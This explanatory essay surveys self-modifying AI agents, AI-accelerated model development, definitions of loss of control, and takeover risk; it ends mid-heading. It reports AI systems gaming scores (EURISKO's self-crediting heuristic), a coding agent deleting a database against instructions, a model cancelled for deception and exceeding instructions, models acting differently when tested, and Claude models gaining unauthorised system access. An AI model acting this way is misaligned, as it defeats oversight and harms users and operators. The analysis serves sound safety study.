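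*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't affect agents that reason with probabilities. It studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. The paper proves that if a plan's value depends only on outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because another plan produces the same behaviour without self-modification and is just as good.

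Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later version of itself. In a more realistic version of the theory, the agent makes each decision separately. To prove that this agent wouldn't want to modify itself either, they had to assume that its separate decisions fit together well, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try more modest assumptions, and present all their results as mathematical sketches.

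People already build self-modifying agents without a solution to this problem. Zhang and colleagues observe that practical systems use statistical evidence instead of the Gödel machine's proofs. Like the box program, these systems test a new version and keep it if it scores well enough.

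## What have self-modifying programs done so far?

Programs that rewrite parts of themselves have existed for more than forty years. The early ones improved for a while and then ran out of useful changes. Since 2025, AI agents have gone much further by rewriting their own scaffolds, and AI companies now use agents to help build the next generation of models.

### EURISKO

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, completed a program called AM that explored mathematics. It used about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has hardly any examples, look for a more general one". Starting from simple ideas about sets, AM reached prime numbers, but then found little of interest. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers, and that the program needed a way to make new heuristics.

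Lenat's next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, with entries for when to apply each heuristic, what it did and how valuable it had been. A heuristic could therefore rewrite other heuristics or itself.

EURISKO's best-known test was a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships under a fixed budget and a long set of rules. EURISKO ran at night, and in the mornings Lenat studied the results, threw out bad ideas and steered the next run. This produced a fleet of almost a hundred slow, heavily armoured ships, which won Lenat the US championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat won again in 1982 with a different fleet. Lenat took about 60 per cent of the credit and gave EURISKO 40 per cent, adding that neither could have won alone.

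Some of EURISKO's changes were useless. One heuristic earned a top rating by adding its own name to the list of creators of other valuable discoveries.

In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown asked why the two programs had worked at all. AM's concepts were short programs in the language Lisp, which is close to mathematics, so a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. As the concepts moved away from their starting point, most changes produced nonsense. EURISKO had the same difficulty with heuristics. Lenat came to believe that such programs levelled off because they contained too little knowledge about the world, so in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

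### Tierra

In 1990 Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote an 80-instruction program that did nothing except copy itself, and released it into Tierra, a simulated computer inside a real one. Tierra occasionally flipped a bit at random, so some copies differed from their parents. When the memory filled up, it deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Ray gave the programs no heuristics or task, but those that copied themselves faster left more descendants.

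Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Some later programs resisted the parasites, and others exploited them. Some descendants could copy themselves with only 22 instructions, several times faster than the ancestor.

Ray had written only the ancestor and the rules of the simulated machine. But the programs got better only at copying themselves in a small memory, and a short program does that best. Once they were short and efficient, they had little left to gain. Ray spent years on a version that ran across many computers, hoping that a more varied environment would favour much more complicated programs, but these did not evolve.

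### Lanier's argument

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked the prediction that computers would soon redesign themselves and overtake people. He argued that software was not keeping up with the exponential growth in hardware speed that believers usually cited. Large programs had become slower and more bloated as chips improved, and they were so brittle that a small change was likely to break a program rather than slightly alter what it did.

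Lanier joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from superintelligent robots. A computer that improved itself would have to rewrite large, brittle programs. People did not know how to do that well, and faster chips would not give the computer that ability.

EURISKO's history supports the premise, since most small changes to most code produce nonsense. But the argument also depends on the assumptions that whatever proposes the changes will be no better at programming than people were in 2000, and that no easy test can separate the harmful changes from the harmless ones.

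### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AI models that can write code removed EURISKO's main handicap, because they have learned from a vast amount of human programming which changes make sense. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used one to build an agent that edits its own scaffold. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but the new system replaces proof with testing. It works like this:

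1. **Archive.** The system keeps a collection of agents, which at first contains one simple agent. That agent consists of an AI model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.
2. **Choice of parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
3. **Self-edit.** The chosen agent reads the records of its own test runs and proposes one new feature. It then receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which creates a new agent.
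4. **Test.** The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it does well, it gets more.
5. **Retention.** The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

With such an archive, the program that looked for the best lamp box could have started at twelve lamps, kept the more expensive eleven-lamp version, and used it to reach the six-lamp version.

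In 2025, researchers ran 80 rounds of self-modification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes real problems in existing software, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long texts, and a step in which the model reviewed several solutions.

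Zhang and colleagues also tested two versions of the system, each with one part missing. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so better agents could not make better edits. In the other, each new agent replaced the last instead of being added to an archive. Both did worse than the full system.

These scores are now out of date. In experiments published in November 2026, the same simple starting scaffold, using a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved 64 per cent of a sample from SWE-bench Verified before it had changed any of its own code. The samples differ, but 80 rounds of self-editing seem to have raised the score less than replacing the model did.

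### Better parents and better evidence

Later systems kept the archive but changed how they used it. An agent with a high score can have poor offspring, for instance if its code is too tangled to build on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea to the biologist Julian Huxley.

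Suppose agent X has solved 6 of 10 tasks, but its clade (X and its descendants together) has solved only 26 of 70. Agent Y has solved 5 of 10, and its clade 50 of 70. The Darwin version would tend to pick X, and the Huxley version Y. To keep some variety, the Huxley version draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its clade's success rate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wider for clades with fewer results, so little-tested agents still have a chance.

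*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead improved how an agent edits itself. The two older systems show an agent the record of one failure and prompt it for a fix. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show the agent two of its own runs on different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the task it failed.

Comparing failed tasks narrows the search for the fault. If a failed task depends on five parts of the scaffold and only one is faulty, a random guess finds it one time in five. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove this advantage for a simplified model, which assumes that the comparisons point to the right parts. In practice, the method raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9 per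 cent with the finished scaffold.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a built-in procedure, which agents cannot edit, to decide what an agent should work on next. Agents that are better at programming still make better edits to themselves, because self-editing is a programming task. But getting better at another kind of task, such as writing poetry, does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

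In *Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026 and revised in November, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made that procedure editable. A hyperagent has a task part that solves problems and an improvement part that rewrites both parts, including itself. The researchers ran each experiment five times and reported the median.

Hyperagents improved at programming about as much as the older system did. Their score on the full Polyglot set rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent.

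The gains were clearer on other tasks, such as predicting whether AI conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. The first hyperagent scored zero, and after 100 rounds the best one scored 71 per cent on papers it had not seen. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at zero. A version that people had adapted to the task reached 59 per cent, though the gap between it and the best hyperagent may be due to chance.

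In another task, the hyperagents wrote the scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised with rules that made it walk, then had to write one that made it raise its body as high as possible. Their score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly better than the 0.348 of a standard rule that rewarded height directly. Most of their rules made the robot jump, whereas those from the adapted older system often only made it stand tall.

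The first agent's score of zero on paper review makes the later gain look larger than it was. That agent failed because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the early progress was learning to use the right one.

Hyperagents also changed how they improved themselves. They wrote code to track their scores from round to round and to store their conclusions. In one stored entry, a hyperagent wrote that its latest version accepted 94 per cent of papers and that accuracy had dropped from 61 to 52 per cent. It attributed this to an over-correction in the previous round, and the next change set stricter grounds for rejection.

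To test whether these habits were useful elsewhere, the researchers gave hyperagents an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that makes improvements and used it to produce 50 new agents.

| What the researchers carried over | Gain in grading score after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Only the task part | 0.10 |
| Only the improvement part | 0.62 |
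| Both parts | 0.63 |

This is good evidence of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, because the system had become better at making improvements, not only at its tasks. But in a longer trial of 200 rounds, in which the improvement part could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The experience seems to have saved time without clearly raising the agents' final performance.

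Zhang and colleagues wrote that their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

### ELITE: self-improvement without test scores

All these systems spend most of their effort on testing. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, asked whether an agent could choose good changes by reading code, without trying the results on any tasks. Schmidhuber, who devised the original Gödel machine, is one of the researchers. Their system, ELITE, was published in November 2026 and goes through these steps in each generation:

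1. The agent reads its own source code and a short history of earlier changes. It proposes seven separate improvements, each aimed at a particular weakness.
2. It carries out each proposal on a fresh copy of itself, which gives seven variants of the same parent.
3. Fixed scripts check that each variant runs, has the necessary interfaces and changes only permitted files. They discard the rest.
4. The AI model compares the surviving variants. It looks for changes that work well together and for those that duplicate one another, conflict, remain unfinished or add needless complexity. Then it writes a new version of the parent that combines a compatible selection.
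5. Stricter scripts try out the new version's tools and its main sequence of steps. If it fails, the parent stays.

One generation combined partial fixes from different variants of the agent. The agent's command tool did not report whether a command had failed, and it hung when a command printed a lot of text. One variant added a failure code but still hung, while another returned all the text but no failure code. The combined version returned 100,000 lines of text and the correct failure code.

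The model can also restrict a change. In a run with another AI model, one variant let the agent edit text that only roughly matched its search text. When asked to replace `timeout_s`, which was not in the file, the agent replaced `timeout_ms` instead. The combined version allowed only differences in the spaces at the end of a line.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley versions on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs to real software. All three began with the same scaffold and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs for each self-modifying system.

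| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE finished less than two tasks behind the better of its rivals. The rivals had used results from the same 60 tasks to guide their changes, whereas ELITE first ran on them in the final evaluation. Zhou and colleagues warn that adaptation to an evaluator can look like general progress if researchers use related tasks both to select agents and to report final scores. The other two columns fit that warning. None of the systems had trained on the tasks in those columns, and only ELITE improved on them by more than a point or two.

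ELITE was also faster and cheaper. A run took about 5 hours and cost around $8. The Darwin version took 43 hours, cost $45 and used 810 trial runs on tasks, while the Huxley version took 16 hours, cost $30 and used 800. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE rose from 33.3 to 45.6 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. This was three to four points below its rivals, but ELITE again did better than they did on the tasks none of them had trained on.

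The bottom row of the table matters most for Lanier's argument. Without the fixed scripts, the whole gain on SWE-bench Pro disappeared, and on the other two sets the agent ended up 13 and 19 points worse than when it started. The scripts catch faults such as using tools in the wrong order or making too many calls, but they do not measure how good a version is. Apparently the model's own judgement was not enough to keep such faults out, and over several generations they did serious damage.

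In the run the researchers examined most closely, only five of ten generations produced a version that passed every check. The first raised the number of solved tasks from 36 to 49 out of 60. The other four added a net three, and two of them made the agent worse. Progress was more even in a run with Claude Opus 5.5 and another scaffold, where the starting agent solved 43 tasks and the first, third and sixth accepted versions solved 44, 48 and 50.

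In all of these experiments, the language model stayed fixed and the agents changed only their scaffolds. Every change was source code that an engineer could read and undo, even though the model that proposed it was as opaque as any other neural network. Such systems have sometimes raised their scores without doing the task any better, as EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic did.

### AI that helps to build its successor

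A fixed model limits how much a better scaffold can achieve. AI companies also replace the model, and they increasingly use AI to build the new one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people wrote the code themselves until 2023, then they copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files.

Fortune (2026) calls the goal of this work "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models design and build their successors with little human help. At present, the self-improving system is an entire company, including its staff, computers and models. The same was true of OS/360, where the "organism" Belady and Lehman described included IBM's programmers.

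METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 measuring how much AI speeds this work up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR relied mainly on an index that combines many test results into one number. The index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused most of this acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

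The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, so they are weaker evidence about open-ended work. Outsiders also cannot check the main argument. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

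OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them without help, up from 23 per cent in March. The results were uneven, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved watching over a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved complex code for running finished models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the overall figure also depends on what they think an agent can manage.

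Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on progress it expected from future models rather than progress it had observed in current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thought observed progress had already met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early warning threshold by July.

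People still make the most consequential decisions. In an earlier September report with the same title, OpenAI wrote that its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It compared its agents to a research intern who carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People also chose the model, the tasks and the rules for accepting a change in the scaffold experiments.

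### Lanier's argument and the runaway forecast

Brittle software can improve itself, although Lanier concluded that it could not. He was right that software is brittle. Half of the generations in ELITE's best-documented run produced nothing usable, and without checks the agent got worse. But a few fixed scripts filtered out enough of the damage for the agent to solve 15 or 16 more tasks out of 60.

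These scaffolds are small, however, and Lanier was writing about large programs. OpenAI's figures are more relevant to those, and they partly support him, since agents did worst on the complex code that runs the company's models. But agents write most of the new code at Anthropic, even though some of its programs are large.

Lanier also overlooked what would produce most of the progress, which was training neural networks. Code tends to break when somebody changes it, but a slight change to one weight in a neural network normally changes the output only slightly. Training can therefore improve a model through billions of small corrections. AI systems became good programmers this way, without anyone first having to solve the problem of brittle code.

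The opposite forecast is that improvement will soon feed on itself and accelerate. Cotra's version starts from METR's figure of a doubled pace. If computing power and better methods each used to supply half of progress, and progress doubles while computing power grows as before, better methods have to supply three times as much as they did. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the gains from better methods with the same computing power takes nine times (3²) as much work. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much work.

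Good ideas also get harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to keep up the faster pace. Cotra roughly guesses that researchers at Anthropic now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, close to the twelvefold gain that staff report informally. Better models should speed them up further, which would help them build still better models. A naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion but allows that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear or the companies could stop.

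The result is very sensitive to how much faster progress is. If progress is 1.4 times as fast rather than twice as fast, the same steps give a gain of about three times instead of nine. If it is 2.9 times as fast, they give a gain of 23 times. The staff's estimate is only an impression, though it comes from people who use the tools every day.

The scaffold experiments provide little evidence of runaway self-improvement. In ELITE's best-documented run, most of the gain came from the first successful change, and experienced hyperagents ended up about where beginners did. The tests may explain part of this, since an agent that already solves 49 of 60 tasks has few left to gain. A more important reason to be cautious about these results is that the underlying model was fixed, which held these systems back but would not limit a company that trains new models.

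METR's assessment is therefore the stronger evidence for the forecast. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But it measured one increase in pace, and a runaway requires each increase to cause another of at least similar size. If the pace rises again in 2027 without faster growth in computing power, the forecast will look much stronger. If it stays at about double, AI's help will have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

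## When does not understanding a system mean losing control of it?

Two influential definitions of losing control of AI lead to very different answers about how often people have already lost control of software.

### Two definitions

A large international group of experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for governments. The report uses the term loss of control only when general-purpose AI systems (those that can do many kinds of task) "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

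The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a lower threshold for loss of control. It defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists this among the four risks that companies following the code must always assess.

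Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, show how much the definitions differ. They mention a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. This was arguably a loss of control under the EU wording, because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it was not one under the safety report's wording, because people regained control easily.

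Stix and colleagues worked from the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control" for a case to count as loss of control. They pointed out that this left it unclear whether a case counts if recovery is possible but very expensive. Under the 2026 wording, it does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency planning on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery, which is sensible because responders can regain control only in the first case.

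The EU code also lists possible causes of a loss of control, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes in full. They include deception, self-improvement and models that autonomously create other models. So the code treats self-modification as a possible cause of losing control, rather than a loss of control in itself.

Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They call an event a "deviation" if it is fairly easy to contain and does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold they adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and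 four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction. The scale is meant to capture both how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt, but the researchers used the same damage estimate for both, so it can't distinguish a brief disaster from a slow one that does as much economic damage.

### Noticing, stopping, correcting and reversing

People have to notice that something is wrong before they can stop a system, correct it or reverse what it has done. Each of these requires a different kind of knowledge.

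To notice a fault, people need to know what a right result looks like, but not how the program produces it. Rosenberg's calculus users could spot a wrong answer without reading any code. The operators in Ohio lost the ability to notice faults in 2003 when their alarms failed, although they could still have disconnected customers to relieve the grid.

Stopping a program usually takes the least understanding. The payroll staff only need access to the machine and permission to switch it off. But some systems are dangerous to stop, such as the software that flies an aircraft.

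Of the ways to control a program, correcting it takes the most understanding, because somebody has to know which change will fix the fault without causing another. Unlike with most software, engineers can often correct a neural network's behaviour without being able to explain it, by training the network further. But they can't be sure what else the training has changed.

Whether people can reverse a program's effects depends mainly on the world outside the program. A team can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it can't make strangers forget a leaked medical record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the company's models.

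### Four cases

The following table gives an example of each combination of understanding and control.

| | People kept control | People lost control |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody understood the system** | The program that looks for the best lamp box | The Morris worm, 1988 |
| **Nobody could explain it at the time** | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Knight Capital's order router, 2012 |

The box program rewrites its own source file, but the file fits on one page, and the shop can delete it or restore an older copy. The other three cases need more explanation.

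### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program he had written to copy itself across the internet without attracting attention. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal court ruling that upheld his conviction, explains what went wrong.

Before installing itself, the worm checked whether the machine already had a copy. Morris expected that some machines would falsely report having one, so one time in seven the worm installed another copy anyway. He badly underestimated how many of these checks each machine would receive. A machine that received 70 would get about ten extra copies, all running at once. Computers at universities, military sites and research laboratories became very slow or crashed.

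When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. But the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late to help.

Morris could have explained every instruction in the program, but he misjudged what it would do on thousands of machines. A better forecast might have persuaded him not to release it. Once it was out, even a complete understanding of it would not have let him stop it, because it was running on other people's computers and he had built in no way to shut it down.

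Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and published fixes, and most sites recovered within days. According to the court, dealing with it cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. People lost control of the worm only temporarily, so it would probably not meet the safety report's definition of loss of control even if it had been an AI system.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which carried out share orders for other brokers, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the company (2013) traces the loss to a series of small oversights:

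1. Knight's order router still contained a function called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into small ones and sent them out until a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the code, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.
2. In 2012 programmers wrote new code for the router. It reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
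3. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.
4. When the market opened, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it went on sending out orders for customers whose shares Knight had already bought or sold.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight's staff knew something was wrong but didn't know what. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old code on those servers then responded to the flag as well, and the losses grew.

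Knight was losing about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to around $50 million, and staff could have done that without understanding Power Peg. But Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect. Their ignorance did so much damage because the engineers tried to diagnose and correct the fault while the market was open, before they had stopped the system.

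Knight could not reverse many of the trades either, because the authorities cancelled trades in only six stocks. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, but it would count as only a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale if an AI system had caused it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose behaviour nobody had designed. The company had planned to release it in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model was meant to run in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and to carry out more complex tasks with less human help.

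On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the press this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested how it reported its own actions.

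OpenAI could make this decision without a theory of the model, but it needed tests that exposed the behaviour and a willingness to give up a launch.

Still, keeping a model from customers is only part of controlling it. Jain said development had to be safe inside the company too, where a model can do harm without being on sale. The decision also relied on the model behaving in tests roughly as it would elsewhere. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, warned in November that this assumption is weakening. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants.

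### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener had described Knight's predicament half a century earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, he argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and cited a program that had learned to beat its programmer at draughts.

Wiener warned that people may understand a machine only when it is too late. He concluded that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt it, its makers have to be sure beforehand that the purpose they have given it is the one they want. He imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules of the game don't match what the country wants, the machine might win on points with a policy that destroys the country.

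The programmer who had lost at draughts was Arthur Samuel of IBM. He replied in the same journal a few months later, using Wiener's title with "A Refutation" added. A machine is not a genie, he wrote, and "it does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

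Samuel and Wiener can both be right, because Samuel's article is about where a machine's behaviour comes from and Wiener's warning is about how soon people can respond to it. Power Peg had no will, and Knight's programmers had written all of it, but the company's engineers still couldn't find out what it was doing before it had lost a fortune. Wiener's argument applies equally to a machine that only follows instructions, provided the instructions are wrong and the machine is fast.

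Samuel's position is harder to defend for neural networks. OpenAI's engineers specified the training procedure that produced GPT-6.1 Astra, so in one sense they put in everything that came out. But nobody at OpenAI intended the model to deceive people. Training doesn't guarantee what Samuel assumed, that a machine that derives its aims by its programmer's rules will have aims close to what the programmer had in mind.

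Agents also make Wiener's problem more common. According to a summary of the 2026 safety report on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, agents work with more autonomy, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

### Are large networks already out of control?

David Auerbach, a writer and former software engineer at Microsoft and Google, argues in *Meganets* (2023) that people have already lost control of some systems. He uses "meganet" to mean a huge, constantly changing network of people and software, such as Facebook or a cryptocurrency. Millions of users react to what the software shows them, the software adjusts to their reactions, and the users then react to the adjustment. By the time the company has analysed a change, the network has changed again, so its engineers can influence it but can't control it precisely.

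This argument doesn't assume that the machine has a hidden will, and it is persuasive as an account of steering. A social network's owner can remove a particular post but can't decide what two billion people will be angry about tomorrow.

It is much weaker as an account of stopping. On 4 October 2021, a faulty command during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. The network did nothing to keep itself going. Facebook's engineers worked to restore it because people depended on it and because six hours of revenue, at the company's average rate for that year, came to about $80 million. Such networks keep running because their owners and users want them to.

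Cryptocurrencies are a harder case because they have no single owner. In 2016 somebody exploited a flaw in an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum network and took about $50 million worth of the network's currency. No one had the authority to cancel the transfer, so undoing it required persuading thousands of people who ran the network to install new software. Ethereum's developers wrote that software, and most of those people installed it. Those who refused kept running the old version as a separate currency.

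Dependence may nevertheless become a form of lost control. The 2026 safety report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that control will be lost gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. If a country's hospitals could not work for a day without some AI system, ministers could still switch it off but would not dare to. Regaining control would then be what the safety report calls "extremely costly".

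People can make it easier to do without a system by preparing in advance, for example by keeping a second system ready or practising without the first. They can do this because a system they merely depend on does nothing to prevent it, whereas a system that pursued a goal might.

### What goals and competence add

The old payroll program may surprise the staff, but it doesn't hinder anyone who tries to correct it. In the Amazon outage, too, the programs didn't change their methods in response to the engineers' interventions. Opacity makes a system's behavior hard to predict, but it doesn't make the system resist attempts to change that behavior.

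Not understanding a system can mean losing control of it when the system has a goal. Here, having a goal means tending towards some result and trying another way when one way fails. A chess program has a goal in this sense, whether or not it wants anything. The 2026 safety report likewise defines the capabilities relevant to loss of control by a system's outputs and their effects, and makes no assumptions about consciousness. The more competent a system is, the more often its other attempts succeed. If the result it tends towards conflicts with what people want, being shut down is another obstacle, and a competent system may find a way past it.

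Opacity makes this worse because people can't tell what a system's goal is by inspecting it. In one experiment that the safety report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, and the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the agent still got around the game well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old place. During training, an agent seeking the coin would have behaved the same way as one seeking that place, so the researchers found the difference only because they thought of moving the coin.

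A system can also learn the wrong goal because people reward the wrong thing. In another experiment, training on people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

The safety report names three conditions for an active loss of control. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must tend to use them for that purpose, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. According to the report, existing systems in February 2026 showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at a level that would allow a loss of control.

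More evidence about the second condition came that July, when Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking for these tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were skilled enough to gain this access while pursuing their task, and did not need any ambition to escape.

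### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that the lectures began with a warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. This is the "impossible" end of the safety report's definition.

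Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies keep developing AI as fast as they can. His figure for the next year alone is about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gives a one-in-three chance that AI could be powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nothing slows progress. These estimates don't contradict each other, because a system could have that power without using it.

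Two reasons for the warning are the recent trend and the limits of existing remedies. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano as saying that the past three to six months had brought roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened. Christiano expects better grading during training to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single existing approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

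These numbers are an experienced researcher's judgement, and nobody has a method for calculating them. The 2026 safety report found that experts disagree widely. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The summer's incidents are some evidence against relying on monitoring, although people did discover them, and none came close to a takeover.

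### METR's review

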